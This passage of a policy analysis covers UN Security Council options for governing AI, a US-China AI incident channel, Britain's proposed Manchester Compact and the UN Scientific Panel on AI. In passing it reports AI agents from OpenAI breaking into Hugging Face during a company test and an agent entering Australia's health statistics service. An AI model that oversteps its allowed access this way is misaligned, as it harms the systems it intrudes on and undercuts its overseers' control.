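The Council could build on this with a narrow resolution requiring states to make their developers test whether models can help people build these weapons, block that use, and report failures. It would resemble the first of Amodei's proposals to the Council. Each state would enforce it through its own law, as Russia says it wants. Kratsios would have no world regulator to object to, but he might still object to an international rule about American companies. This is the binding measure the Council is most likely to adopt, though the chance is small unless the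 American position changes.

Resolution 1540 is a poor model for regulating AI companies more generally. Nearly every government already regarded a private nerve-gas factory as a crime, and the resolution required them to act on that view. No government sees OpenAI or DeepSeek that way. The United States and China both want their companies to build more capable models and to sell or give those models to the rest of the world.

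The controls also depend on treaties and lists that name particular chemicals, germs and equipment, and nobody has agreed on a comparable list of dangerous AI capabilities. Customs officers can stop a centrifuge at a border but not a file of model weights. Resolution 1540 is about people who want weapons, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face.

Several governments complained in 2004 that 15 countries were writing laws for all the others. The complaint would be louder over AI, because many countries already feel that a few rich ones are making the decisions about it.

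### Is the Council equipped for AI?

Even if its members agreed, the Council would be short of expertise. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 study from the Center on International Cooperation, argues that the Council knows about AI's risks but has no good way of acting on them. It identifies five gaps, three of which bear directly on the September meeting.

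The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI. It also struggles to determine who is responsible for harm done with AI, because its founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct could be traced. In the July attack, for example, even Hugging Face could not at first identify its attacker. The Council has also hardly begun to work out when AI would amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.

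The other two concern the Council's daily work. Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries, and they lag behind the rest of the UN in using it themselves, for example to monitor sanctions.

The study suggests using what already exists rather than creating a new committee, because the permanent members would have to agree on one and at present they do not. The Council could hold recurring briefings on AI, ask its expert panels to track violations that involve the technology, and clarify how Article 39 applies. A member made a similar suggestion at the informal meeting of April 2025. According to Security Council Report, the member pointed out that some Council committees already review new technologies from time to time and thought the whole Council could do the same.

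According to the study, the Council has most of the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them. This is convincing for briefings and expert panels, which need few resources, but less so for frontier models, because no existing panel has access to a developer's records. The study is mainly about AI in armed conflict, such as automated targeting and disinformation, so an accident in a company's own test is only marginally within its scope.

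The Council's informal dialogue of 2 September 2026 was about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The study describes these uses as a less contested starting point, because the permanent members developing military AI will resist limits on it.

According to the study, talk is also useful because governments that repeat a principle such as "meaningful human control" in one debate after another can contribute to customary international law. These unwritten rules bind states because states follow them and believe they must. The process is slow, and a state that consistently objects while a rule is forming is usually not bound by it. Kratsios's speech might count as such an objection to global rules for AI. Human control over weapons has a better chance of becoming customary law because fewer governments openly oppose it.

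### What the meeting itself produced

The Council apparently adopted no text on 23 September. 尚 and 谭 mention no statement or resolution in their Xinhua report, and the Center on International Cooperation calls the event a ministerial-level briefing, a format that commonly ends without one. The direct results were therefore the positions that speakers put on record. France continued its campaign with Barrot's essay in October and its ambassador's call for stronger international rules in November.

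AI was widely discussed at the UN that week, so it is hard to credit any later decision to one meeting. The subject came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Two larger initiatives followed within ten weeks, one between the United States and China and one led by Britain, but both had begun before the Council met.

### An alert channel between Washington and Beijing

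On the day of the meeting, a Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post reported that the United States and China had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. That week, at the summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, they agreed to set one up. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements in which both governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November.

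The two texts differ in one respect, which is that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use its term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI, so the difference may be trivial. But many researchers use it for machines far more capable than people, and by that definition a channel for super intelligence incidents would cover almost no existing systems.

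The Council meeting did not cause this agreement. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) appeared on 21 September, two days before the meeting. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. The warnings in New York may have made the agreement easier to defend at home, but neither government credited the Council in its announcement.

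Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the new working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

#### When would either side call?

On 11 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the next dialogue, in Shenzhen, to include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release. This is close to what Altman and Amodei had asked the Council for, although the US government had told the Council it wanted no new global structure. Washington seems much more willing to discuss such measures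 with its rival China than with all countries together.

Six days later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel to the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warned that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

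LaRoche's worry is close to the European diplomat's, that algorithms might one day start a war. A direct line between the two capitals is probably more useful against that danger than anything the Council could adopt, because a misunderstanding may have to be cleared up in minutes.

The line between Washington and Beijing has two serious limits. A government can only report what it knows, so it depends on developers to tell it first, and neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can see what a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model is doing abroad. The line also leaves out every other country, so Australia would not have learned from it in June 2026 about the OpenAI agent in its health statistics service. As far as OpenAI could tell, the agent did not reach individual patients' records.

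#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this is one side's account, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a system once.

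### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's plan also predates the meeting. Stanciuc (2026) reported it the day before in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, and said Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Miliband then promoted the plan in his speech to the Council.

The plan got a name and some content on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement by the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

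- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham did not present this as a follow-up to the Council. He said that recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies suggested that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human help. The institute had also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also mentioned a recent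 cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

The second and third guardrails cover much of what the briefers asked for in New York, but the list leaves out Bengio's licensing proposal. The first guardrail would be hard to apply to downloadable models such as DeepSeek's, because everyone who runs a copy would have the duty to step in.

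The G20 has some advantages over the Council. Its members include all five permanent members of the Council, along with India, Japan, Brazil, South Korea and other countries with a large stake in AI. But it cannot make binding law, and because it works by consensus, the United States could block the Compact there as easily as it could veto a resolution. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. China might be easier to persuade, since Trump had rejected global rules in Shenzhen only eleven days before Burnham named the Compact.

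Britain is more likely to succeed if the Compact sets out shared methods rather than creating a new authority. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. National institutes could use the same tests without a body to supervise them, and the United States was already discussing something similar with China.

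### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly has moved faster than the Council because nobody can veto its decisions. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern it, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly settled the details in August 2025 and launched the Dialogue at a gathering in New York that September. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the gathering as part of a major UN effort to assess the technology.

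The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It reviews the evidence and reports every year to the Global Dialogue, which alternates between Geneva and New York. The Panel is not supposed to tell governments what to do, but its work can still be timely. It published an account of the Hugging Face attack as the Assembly opened in September 2026.

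Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Separating it from military AI makes sense in theory, but the July agents were a civilian company's product and did what a hostile state's hackers might do. A war set off by interacting algorithms would also involve both civilian and military systems.

Two of the 40 members the Assembly appointed to the Panel in February 2026 are Chinese scientists, the most the rules allow of any one nationality. Song Haitao is an AI researcher from Shanghai, and Wang Jian, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business. Wang knows a large Chinese AI company from the inside, but he does not represent Alibaba on the Panel, and neither scientist comes from DeepSeek.

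The Global Dialogue is open to companies as well as governments, so DeepSeek could speak there without an invitation from the Security Council. China's government has taken part since the launch, but it is not clear whether DeepSeek has.

The United States voted against the Panel's membership in February and lost 117 to 2. In the Council, it could have vetoed a resolution. The Center on International Cooperation's study found that the Council has no systematic way to draw on work like the Panel's, though it heard from Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, in September. Inviting a speaker is procedural, so nine members could invite the Panel back every year even if the United States objected.
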